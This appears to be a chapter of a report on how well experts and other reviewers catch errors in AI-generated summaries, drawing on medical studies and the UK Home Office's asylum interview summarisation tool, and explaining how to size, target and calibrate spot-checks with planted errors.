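Checking the source may even make a reader more confident in an error when the scope or definition is wrong, as with the 900 cancellation requests in March. In Nahar and colleagues' study, people who saw search results were more confident in their ratings of correct answers than people who saw none. The 900 looks like a correct answer to an engineer who doesn't know about the import.

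Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong claims, of which 60 contradict the source and 40 match it. The CSIRO participants who had the whole article caught 74% of the claims that contradicted it. A reader who did the same here, but caught none of the claims that match the source, would reject 44 claims. Of the 56 errors that remained, 40 (71%) would match the source. If the reader caught every claim that contradicts the source, those 40 would still be in the report.

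## Do domain experts catch what others miss?

Readers need domain knowledge to see errors that match the source, so the obvious remedy is to have the output read by a domain expert, someone who knows what the data mean and how they came about, whether or not they can program. Experiments with doctors and scientists suggest that experts catch more errors than outsiders do. They still miss many, and how many seems to depend on the task they are doing as they read.

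### The same wrong answers, shown to three groups

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues showed the same errors to experts and non-experts, which few experiments have done. They had GPT-3.5 write plausible wrong answers to about three quarters of a set of real health questions. One wrong answer gave cold air and too much dairy as the causes of pneumonia. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine judged a sample of 500 answers, and so did thirty people without one. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers. Three models also judged the answers, and the best was GPT-4, a 2023 model.

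| Source of the questions | Experts' score | Laypeople's score | GPT-4's score | Experts' catch rate | Laypeople's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 | about 78% | about 59% |
| Questions the public sent to a US medical library | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 | about 60% | about 47% |
| Public questions about medicines | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | about 73% | about 55% |

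The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "fabricated" and "sound". The F1 score for each verdict is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of those verdicts that were right and recall R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it. Tossing a coin for every answer would score about 0.47. The catch rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that the sample had the same proportion of wrong answers as the full set.

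Across all the questions, the experts scored 0.70, the laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4 did, but the gap between experts and laypeople is less likely to change.

The experts did worst on the questions sent to the medical library, where they also rejected about four in ten of the sound answers. These questions average 42 words, compared with seven or eight in the other two sets, and some describe a personal situation, such as that of an airport worker who wants to know when they can safely return to work after shingles. General medical knowledge may help less when the right answer depends on the details of a case.

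The experts also said they had looked things up on sites such as UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and the website of Britain's National Health Service. Part of their advantage may have come from knowing what to doubt and where to check it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the experts' reasons along with each answer, its scores rose by five to seven points out of a hundred.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.83 for the experts' agreement with the intended labels, but their plain rate of agreement was 59 to 81%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and can't exceed the plain rate, so the two results can't describe the same judgements.

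### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) compares how experts and a developer describe the same faults. The researchers built a tool that uses Mixtral, a fairly small model from 2023, to answer questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about papers of their own and commented on the tool's answers. The scientists and the tool's developer then separately labelled the faults described in the comments. They produced 49 different labels, of which 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer.

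One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. The scientist objected that the answer left out the main early test, from which the team drew most of its lessons about improving the array, and labelled this an error of chronology and an incomplete answer. The developer, who could read the scientist's comment, labelled the same answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The developer's labels are correct, but no one could work out from them what to fix.

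The team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists, all recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then each asked the tool 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions based on the error patterns. For some of the patterns, the table shows how many of the ten scientists reported each one at each stage.

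| Error in the answer | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details, such as authors or journals | 1 | 8 |

The scientists could see without help that an answer had described their work incorrectly. One read that a diffractive optic works through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", and pointed out that it works through diffraction, as its name suggests. Most other readers would take the answer's explanation for a competent definition.

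But almost nobody checked the citations until the list prompted them to. Only one scientist noticed a false citation without the list, because the tool had got that scientist's own name wrong. The paper's table attributes eight more such finds to the list, though the text names only five of the scientists. Some of those finds may have come simply from rereading the answers, since no group reread them without the list. The scientists also found the list tiring.

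An engineer who knows nothing about optics or microphones could have caught the false citations by looking them up. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating such checks so that experts have time for errors of meaning. That would suit most summary tools, because experts seem to check what interests them in a text, which rarely includes reference numbers or page numbers.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

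These scientists had two hours and no other task than to criticise. Biro and colleagues tested doctors on something closer to their daily work, in an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

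- One had a typing error in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that physicians, on average, missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and that only one physician addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

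The one-third catch rate can't be carried over to summaries, because the physicians were checking draft replies. A person who checks a summary compares it with a record, but these physicians had to judge whether advice suited the patient's message, and to get a reply out. The experiment also had no laypeople and no doctors writing replies without AI, so it can't show whether doctors are better than other people at spotting such errors, or whether the AI made the doctors' replies worse.

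The study does show that having the knowledge isn't enough to catch an error. Primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis, yet only five of the 20 objected to the reply about the stomach bug. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, people could review a more accurate tool less carefully, because its rarer errors give them more reason to expect none.

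### Knowing the field and knowing the event

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied physicians who had the further advantage of having been present at the consultations. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The tool drafted 7,545 notes in two months of 2024, and the physicians rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit and after a median delay of 3.9 hours.

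The physicians reported missing information in 18% of the notes and invented information in 11.5%. They also reported that 9.3% of the notes misstated something from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. A note could have more than one kind of error. They judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected. About two thirds of the notes had no problems.

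Some of the errors would have been invisible to any doctor who had not held the visit:

- The tool recorded an anxiety medication as the patient's, when it was the spouse's.
- It wrote that the patient should have blood drawn in one week, when the physician had meant one week before the next appointment.
- It added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

Many patients take anxiety medication, and a blood test in a week is an ordinary instruction, so an excellent physician from another clinic could only say that the note looked reasonable. Knowing whether it was accurate requires having been there, like the support coordinator who remembers the ticket import.

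Catching other errors also required knowledge of the field. In one note, the tool reported the results of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, as those of an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan. In another, it named the wrong kind of ovarian tumour. The patient, who was also in the room, would have known whose medication it was but might well have missed both of these errors.

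The percentages include only errors that the physicians noticed, based on what they remembered of the visits, since nobody compared the notes with recordings. A physician who had forgotten a remark about a supplement couldn't report it as missing. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to rate. The true error rates could be higher or lower.

The tool's vendor supplied figures on how much the physicians had edited 960 of the notes. They left 14.9% of these notes unchanged, and individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking such figures over time as a sign of whether physicians are still paying attention. A sudden change would be worth investigating, but the level alone is weak evidence of attention. An unedited note may have needed no changes, and the physicians in Biro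 and colleagues' study often edited a draft without removing its error.

### Are omissions the hardest errors to notice?

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to find. Language models have more trouble finding omissions than false statements, but the evidence about people is less consistent.

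The best measurement comes from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Three clinicians read AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays beside the full source, marked important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions in the 38 reviews they did without further help, and took 11.4 minutes per review. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. All three were among the paper's authors, so they knew better than most reviewers what to look for.

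In the same reviews, the clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source didn't support. By these figures, omissions were no harder to deal with than fabrications. But the comparison is rough, because one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which can remove a false sentence that nobody noticed.

Biro and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. The physicians missed all four errors about equally often, though two were false or outdated statements and two were failures to mention an emergency. Fox and colleagues' remark that physicians catch omissions about as often as other errors appears to be based on this experiment, and four drafts are very little evidence for it.

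For people who know the material well, a large omission can be one of the easier errors to see. Eight of the ten scientists noticed without prompting that an answer had missed the main point of their paper, while only one noticed an invented citation. Several worried that a reader who didn't know the paper couldn't tell that a section was missing. How hard an omission is to notice seems to depend mainly on whether the reader already has an idea of what should be there.

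Experts disagree about which small omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed 250 possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged each one independently. Both clinicians accepted 71 as clinically meaningful, and only one accepted another 70.

Such disagreement also affects Bedi and colleagues' 50.4% figure. GPT-5 had generated the list of omissions that counted, based on a summary written by a person. The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those were on GPT-5's list. The clinicians may have marked too many sentences, or the list may have been too short. Either way, some of the omissions they seemed to miss reflect a difference of opinion about what counts as an omission.

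Clinicians' own notes are not a firm standard either. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The most common discrepancies were missing facts, though some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a short note has to leave things out.

A form that tells reviewers where to look can help, because "Did the summary leave out any examination findings?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two emergency doctors in training compared each of 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original note under ten headings, such as allergies, examination findings and test results. A senior physician settled disagreements. They found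 that 47% of the summaries left out something relevant. One didn't mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose, and another omitted that staff had called an emergency stroke team. The model dates from 2023, so the rate is out of date, but reviewers can still use the procedure.

The two doctors agreed on about 92% of their judgements about omissions before discussing them, but much of this agreement was on easy cases, because they judged every heading in every summary and most headings had nothing missing. The clinicians in *OmitEHR* saw only passages that the software had already flagged, so the two results may not conflict.

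### What a useful expert review requires

Expert review can remove most of the serious errors in a text. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence read strangely, so these errors were probably easier to notice than those in a fluent summary.

Of these experiments, only Bedi and colleagues' changed a single working condition. In 37 further reviews, software marked passages that might be missing from the summary or unsupported by the source. The clinicians themselves then found 60.3% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% without the marks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other explanations for why some reviews are better than others rest partly on inference. The clearest requirement is that the reviewer opens the source. An expert who reads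 only the summary can judge better than a layperson whether it is plausible, but can still miss a plausible error such as aspirin for ankle pain. Taylor and colleagues' physicians didn't need a recording because they remembered the visit, but their memory would have been much less useful a month later.

Reading the source takes time. At Bedi and colleagues' 11.4 minutes per review, 1,000 summaries would take one clinician about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The VA's deadline in February 2025 would have left a single office 38 seconds for each contract action. In 38 seconds, a specialist can approve or reject a contract they already know about, but they can't read it. Most organisations can realistically either check everything hurriedly or check a sample properly.

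The reviewer's task also matters. Agarwal and colleagues' experts, who only had to say whether an answer contained a fabrication, caught 60 to 78% of the wrong ones. Biro and colleagues' physicians, who were working through a list of messages, caught about a third. The errors and the people also differed, so the task can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with people finding fewer errors when their main aim is to finish something else. Asking a nurse to "have a look at" a summary before filing it is therefore a weaker check than asking her to find what is wrong with it, preferably with a short list of the errors that experts tend to miss.

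Finally, the reviewer should know the particular case as well as the field, but sometimes nobody does. A caseworker deciding an asylum claim in the UK, for example, may have years of experience and still be reading about an interview that someone else conducted. The caseworker can then rely on the transcript in place of first-hand knowledge. The team can't rely on the tickets in the same way to check the ticket report, because the tickets carry the wrong dates. They would have to ask whoever handled the tickets in March.

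A skilled reviewer can catch errors only in the outputs she reads. Suppose the expert who catches 70% of wrong claims is busy and approves half of the reports without reading them. Her catch rate over all the reports falls to 35%. If 5% of the tool's claims are wrong, about 3.3% of the claims she accepts will be wrong, compared with 1.6% if she had read everything. Her name would be on all of the reports, and nothing would show which half she had read.

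## What did specialists find in the UK's asylum interview summaries?

In 2024 the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, tested an AI tool that summarises interviews with people seeking asylum. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and rejected 9%. In April 2026 the Home Office gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers, and since then specialists have checked only a small sample.

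### The 2024 pilots

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim may need to return to it weeks later. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to turn the transcript into a short document. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in two offices. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not; in the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. The groups with the tool logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

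Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Participants logged their own times, and the Home Office picked the two offices because they were available.

The 23-minute saving also doesn't include the time specialists spent checking summaries, which the evaluation doesn't report. A specialist who spent as long on a transcript as a caseworker without the tool would need 72 minutes, about three times the saving. An organisation can spend that time in a trial, but doing so in daily use would defeat the purpose of the tool.

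The specialists removed any summary they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without one. The evaluation doesn't give an example of an error or separate the inaccurate summaries from the incomplete ones. Someone later requested more information about the pilots' evaluation, but the UK's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold it, according to ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

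Twenty-six of the 60 caseworkers in the first pilot answered a survey. Six of them (23%) had used the remaining summaries and were not fully confident in the information. Twenty found that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office left out the replies to a second survey, which only six people answered.

*Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But* (2025), a Byline Times article by the campaign group Foxglove, repeats a news report that half of the caseworkers in the trial said the tool gave them wrong information. The official evaluation does not include this figure.

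The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. If a summary states that police arrested the claimant's brother in 2019, a caseworker who doubts this has to search perhaps 50 pages for the source passage, which won't exist if the statement is fabricated.

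### What the pilots could show about decisions

The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality". Its reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion of each passed. They didn't attribute any of the failures to the tool.

But no caseworker in the pilots received a summary that the specialists had rejected. The result therefore applies to screened summaries, and is little evidence of what happens when the faulty 9% reach caseworkers too. The Home Office could have tested this by giving caseworkers unscreened summaries of closed cases and counting the errors they noticed.

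The evidence is limited even for screened summaries, because the evaluation doesn't say how many decisions the reviewers sampled. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that only 51% of decisions sampled for these checks were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes both pilots. If about half of the decisions in each group passed, even a review of all 429 cases would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse or better without the reviewers detecting it.

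The specialists may also have missed some faulty summaries. If they caught 70% of them and wrongly rejected none, about 13% of all the summaries were faulty, as were about 4% of those that caseworkers used.

### Were the specialists experts in asylum work?

The evaluation calls the reviewers "technical specialists" and doesn't explain the term. They may have been software staff, who could have compared names and dates with the transcript but might not have known which details matter to an asylum claim.

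The term more likely means experienced asylum staff. Tuckett uses it for specialists in the offices that decide claims. They assess caseworkers' interviews and decisions, give caseworkers feedback and approve requests for longer interviews. They would know, for example, that a passing remark about a visit from the police could be central to a claim, and would notice if the summary left it out. The shared job title suggests but doesn't prove that these specialists did the review.

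Their judgements also vary in quality. Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the specialists' work every two months, though some offices don't do this. The senior caseworkers found 28% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory in the year that included the pilots, and 38% in the year to October 2025. Comparing a summary with a transcript is simpler than judging a whole decision, so the specialists probably did better in the pilots. Still, nobody has published a second check, so the 9% is best read as the share that these reviewers objected to.

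Even with the transcript, reviewers can't always tell what is missing from the interview. Tuckett's inspectors found cases where the interviewer had asked claimants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. A summary of such a transcript can be completely accurate and still omit the most important part of the claim.

### From checking every summary to checking a few

The Home Office's evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy closely in the early stages. Members of Parliament asked about progress in April 2026. On 20 April, Norris, the minister then responsible, gave the pilots' figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer to a question about error rates (*Asylum*, 2026). The next day, Norris described the tool as "still in development and testing", and it went live on 27 April.

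Another question was how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a reply dated 28 April, Norris didn't mention any check before use. The Home Office already had expert testing and an error-report inbox for a second AI tool, which searches country policy information. Norris wrote that the same approach for the summaries "is being set out", so the summary tool was in use before its monitoring was fully in place. Norris didn't mention references to the transcript either. The evaluation had said the Home Office could reconsider them, but there is no public sign that it has added them.

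Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported the first results from live use in October 2026. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants to ban AI from immigration decisions. The report identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its findings come from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information requests. Illingworth's critical blog post, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), quotes further details from one of the Home Office's responses.

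| | 2024 pilots | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 45 (22%) at a first review; 30 (15%) at a second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

Of the 203 summaries in the live checks, 139 passed the first review and 45 failed it. The published figures don't account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Those 30 can reasonably be treated as the confirmed failures, but the specialists evidently disagreed about many of the others.

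Even 15% is well above the pilots' 9%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 20%, but the Home Office hasn't published how it chose them. The exact test for a failure is also unclear, as EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* notes. A summary could now fail for being unhelpful, which may not have been grounds for removal in 2024.

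The new test seems more lenient about omissions. According to Illingworth, reviewers also score a summary for relevance, including whether it leaves out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. A reviewer could still fail such a summary by calling it unhelpful, but the failure rate probably doesn't count some summaries that would have been removed in the pilots because of omissions.

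Open Rights Group calculates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the number of cases the Home Office handles, but the tool was live for only three of those months. Seventy thousand is also more than the number of people waiting for a first decision in October 2025, which Tuckett puts at about 58,500. If there were 10,000 summaries, the specialists checked 2%. Either way, nearly all the summaries went to caseworkers without a specialist's check.

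If the 15% is typical, about 150 in every 1,000 of those summaries would fail the specialists' test, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Specialists asked to look for faults objected to 45 of 203 summaries. Yet the inbox where caseworkers can report a bad summary received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth, although caseworkers were using thousands of summaries. Some caseworkers probably noticed errors and didn't report them, so the number of reports doesn't show how many errors they caught, and the Home Office can't rely on complaints to learn how accurate the tool is.

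### Does reading all the evidence solve the problem?

The government's main reply to its critics is that the summary is only an aid. Norris said caseworkers "are required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant", and quality checks on decisions cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do read the whole transcript, a faulty summary should do much less harm.

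The Home Office measured how much time the tool saved caseworkers when they reviewed interview transcripts. In March 2026, Norris told Parliament that the saving was 23 minutes and, in the same answer, that the tool "cannot" replace any part of the decision-making process. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

Someone who already knows the outline of a case can read about it faster, and a caseworker who has read the transcript once may need only a reminder before writing the decision. Caseworkers in the pilots described the summary as a refresher. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, they could have read a transcript of about 12,000 words in 49 minutes, but they would have had to skim a longer one. The Home Office hasn't published the average length of the transcripts or recorded how much of each one people read,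 so it's unclear from the pilots whether caseworkers followed the rule.

They spent about a third less time with the only document that could reveal an error in the summary. The summary had no references, so they couldn't have saved much of that time by going straight to the right page. They most likely read faster or reread less, and both make it harder to notice that the summary has changed a date or left out an incident. Participants in the sneezing experiment who skimmed the article also tended to leave more errors in their summaries.

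Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) points out that the rules don't require caseworkers to compare the summary with the transcript. The minister says they must read both, but a caseworker can do that and still miss differences between them, especially if reading the summary first has shaped what they expect to find in the transcript.

Caseworkers who conducted the interview have an advantage in checking its summary, much like the physicians who reviewed notes of their own consultations. In Tuckett's survey of July 2025, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person interviews the claimant and decides the claim. But their memories fade, and caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job, so many claims must pass to somebody who never met the claimant. Caseworkers also face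 strong pressure to work quickly. In the same survey, 84% said that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality.

The quality checks on decisions are a limited safeguard. The Home Office aims to sample 2% of decisions, and reviewers check whether the caseworker considered the evidence but do not assess the summary. A reviewer would have to read the transcript to discover that a decision had repeated an error from the summary.

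Open Rights Group also doubts that the tool has made the system faster. According to EIN, the group found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The 23 minutes saved per transcript haven't yet led to more decisions overall, but these figures don't show that the tool slowed anything down, because staffing, priorities and the mix of cases could all have changed.

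### The person who knows the case best

Claimants could immediately recognise many errors in the summaries, including some that also appear in the transcript. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary. In April 2026, Norris confirmed that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the tools it uses on their claims.

In *Legal Opinion* (March 2026), three barristers warn that the tool creates new text and may "filter out" crucial information before the caseworker considers it. They conclude that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it. Open Rights Group, the tool's main critic, commissioned the opinion, and a court might disagree with it.

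The group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and pay for an independent audit. The department has no plans for one because, it says, the tool is still at an early stage. A smaller step would be to send claimants the summary along with the transcript. Many would need a translation or a lawyer's help to read it, and some might try to improve their story instead of correcting the summary. But a caseworker could check any correction against the transcript and would know which passage to look for.

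## How many outputs should an expert check, and which ones?

Like the Home Office, most organisations that use AI summaries can check only a small share of them. Usually, a reviewer spot-checks a sample by comparing each summary with its source. The value of a spot-check depends as much on how the team picks the sample, and on what share of the errors the reviewer catches, as on how many summaries she reads.

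### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share p of a tool's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer's catch rate is s. If she picks one output at random, the chance that it is wrong and that she notices is p × s, so the chance that she finds nothing is 1 − ps. If errors are independent, the chance that she finds nothing in n outputs is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance that she finds at least one error is therefore:

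1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The table shows the results when 2% of the outputs are wrong.

| | Catch rate of 80% | Catch rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error in 50 checks | 55% | 18% |
| Chance of finding an error in 100 checks | 80% | 33% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance | 186 | 748 |

A reviewer who is a quarter as likely to notice an error has to read about four times as many outputs. Clinicians in one experiment took 11.4 minutes per output. At that rate, 186 checks would take 35 hours and 748 would take 142. However many outputs she checks, a reviewer won't find a kind of error she can't recognise.

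Vets use the same formula to decide whether a region is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of such methods that no sample can prove that there are no infected animals. Vets therefore choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and test enough animals to be likely to find a case if the disease is at least that common. A team that checks summaries similarly has to choose the error rate it can tolerate. The better reviewer needs 186 checks if that rate is 2%, and 748 if it is 0.5%.

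The formula ignores false alarms, because vets normally retest an animal that tests positive. A team should likewise confirm each suspected error before counting it. The formula also assumes a very large number of outputs, so a batch of a few hundred needs somewhat fewer checks.

### When a check finds nothing

When a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the reviewer never misses an error, the usual upper limit is the error rate p at which a check of n outputs would find no errors 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

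Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon with no complications in 100 patients could still have a true complication rate of 3%. The approximation works for samples of more than 30.

A reviewer who misses some errors must also divide by the share she catches, s, so the upper limit after n checks without an error is about 3/(ns). After 100 such checks, the limit is near 3.7% if she catches 80% of errors, but near 15% if she catches 20%. So an engineer who doesn't know the data can truthfully report that she checked 100 outputs and found nothing wrong, even when one in seven is wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

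When the expert does find errors, the error rate can also be estimated by dividing the rate she finds by the share of errors she catches. With three confirmed errors in 100 checks, the estimated rate is about 4% if she catches 80% of errors and 15% if she catches 20%.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

In experiments with doctors, catch rates ranged from about a third to more than three quarters, so a team can't safely assume that any of these rates applies to its own reviewer. It can measure her catch rate by planting errors. Someone changes some of the outputs that an expert has confirmed, mixes them with ordinary outputs and counts how many of the planted errors the reviewer flags. That person keeps a list of the changes and reverses them before anyone uses the outputs. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence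 interval of 48% to 85%. If she catches 35 of 50, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval runs from 56% to 81%.

Airports already do this with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects pre-recorded images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-rays of real luggage. Screeners get feedback from the software, and airports use the results to measure performance.

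The planted errors have to resemble the ones the tool makes. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The first set was too easy, so Litvak made the errors subtler and deleted some passages instead of only changing them. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers took, and no system pointed out that some measures might be unreported. The reviewers would have looked better if the test had included only false statements, so it makes sense to calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

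*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a set of errors that would suit a reporting tool. The researchers replaced a correct figure in a financial draft with one from an earlier period, a year-to-date total, another company's figure, a number with two digits swapped, or a ratio with the wrong numerator. Most of these look normal because they are real numbers in the wrong place. An AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts caught a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught all of them.

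All of those errors conflicted with the accounts. Errors that match the source are harder to plant, and researchers sometimes exclude them on purpose. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed some of an AI's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then showed the scores to 12 experienced teachers. They told the teachers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The teachers' agreement ratings were lower for a planted score than for a correct one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had dropped any planted error that teachers would need knowledge from outside the video to recognise. That made the test fair to the teachers, but a team that did the same would leave out the errors its engineers are most likely to miss.

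The support coordinator is the best person to design the planted errors for the ticket report, because she can list mistakes that have happened before, such as a count that includes imported tickets or test accounts. If an engineer catches 80% of altered details but only 5% of scope errors, and the tool makes equal numbers of each, the engineer's overall catch rate is 42.5%.

Planting errors also affects how well people search. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding extra trials with planted targets raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, planting one letter didn't help them find a different letter that the researchers never planted.

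Searching for letters is very different from reading a report, but the results suggest that a reviewer may catch a larger share of errors during a test than in an ordinary week, which would make the measured catch rate too high. A team could avoid this by planting a few errors all the time, and by varying them so that reviewers don't learn to look for only one kind.

### Random and targeted samples

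To estimate an error rate, a team needs a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection. The first 50 outputs of the month are not a random sample, nor are 50 that the reviewer happened to notice. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), researchers hired two students to check 200 random segments of financial analysts' reports that a language model had processed. The model failed to respond on two segments, and the students' checks put its accuracy on the other 198 at 73%. The margin of error is about six percentage points. It would be nearly the same whether the sample came from a thousand segments or a million, because it depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

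The 73% also depends on the students' judgement, since some of the errors were differences of opinion. For example, one student objected that the model had filed the topic "COVID impact" under news about the company instead of the wider economy, but according to the paper either choice makes sense.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors that are rare or concentrated in one place. Suppose the ticket tool mislabels 20% of the 600 imported tickets and 1% of the other 9,400, or about 2% overall. An expert who catches 80% of errors and checks 50 random tickets has a 58% chance of finding one. If she checks 50 imported tickets instead, she is almost certain to find one. Vets call targeting checks this way risk-based sampling. Costly errors also justify targeted checks. If one wrong claim could end a contract for patient lifts, someone should check that claim every time.

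A targeted sample gives a misleading error rate unless the team weights each group by its share of all tickets. If the expert finds 10 errors in 50 imported tickets and 2 in 150 others, her raw error rate is 12 in 200, or 6%. But imported tickets make up only 6% of the total, so the weighted rate is 6% × 20% + 94% × 1.3%, or about 2.5%.

Targeting also depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that flags doubtful payments for human review in the main US food-assistance programme. The table shows how many jurisdictions reached the study's target.

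| Share of detectable errors the AI flags | Reviewing flagged cases only | Adding ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Ordinary review helped because it also covered cases the AI hadn't flagged. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, it missed some types entirely. These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but they support choosing part of any sample at random. A team that can check 200 outputs a month might choose 150 at random and let the coordinator pick the other 50.

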